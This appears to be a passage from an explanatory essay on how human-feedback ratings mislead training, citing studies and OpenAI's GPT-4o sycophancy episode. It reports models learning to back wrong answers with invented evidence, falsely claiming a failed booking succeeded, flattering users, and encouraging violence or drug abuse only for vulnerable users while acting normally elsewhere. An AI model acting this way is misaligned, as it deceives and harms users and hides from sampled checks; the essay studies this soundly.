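| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Rose by 18.3 points |

The outputs became more convincing but hardly more correct. For example, the question-answering models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

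A correction based on old error rates can be badly wrong if the rates change this much. Suppose half of the answers are correct before and after training, and evaluators always accept 80% of correct answers. With the figures in the second row, overall approval rises from 63% to 75%. A developer who used the old error rates to correct the new approval rate would conclude that 85% of answers are now correct.

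Wen and colleagues' results are in serious doubt, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argue that major bugs may explain much of the effect by making the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

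In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the model's booking tool failed and users tended to give poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage violence and drug abuse when users would reward it for doing so.

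In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from background details suggesting they were gullible or dependent, and it behaved normally with everyone else. As with the drug-dose comparisons, assuming that at most 2% of ratings were corrupt would have been correct overall but would not have protected the small group where the corrupt ratings were concentrated.

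Checks on a random sample could also miss the problem, since 200 conversations would include only about four with vulnerable users. Adding safety examples to the training data and using a language model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The study shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit such ratings, but not how often real people would give them, because all the users were simulated.

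### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses. Since OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the problem the ratings caused.

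Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this one probably shared the biases of the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user results were positive. When two feedback channels both depend on what users like, one is unlikely to reveal the other's errors. The testers' doubts were too vague to identify the problem, but they suggest that a channel with different weaknesses can help.

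The users' ratings could not have shown whether the update was a mistake. People may have enjoyed flattery that they would not endorse on reflection, or they may have really wanted a more agreeable assistant. OpenAI rejected the behaviour partly because its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. This was a decision about the intended objective that the ratings did not determine.

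OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and plans to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This would add a different feedback channel, but that channel could also have errors. For example, people may remain satisfied with an assistant they have become too dependent on.

The same difficulty arises in studies of real ratings. Repeating a question reveals raters who change their minds, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may look perfectly consistent. An answer key can expose factual mistakes, but there is no key for how much detail an answer should include or how to comfort someone.
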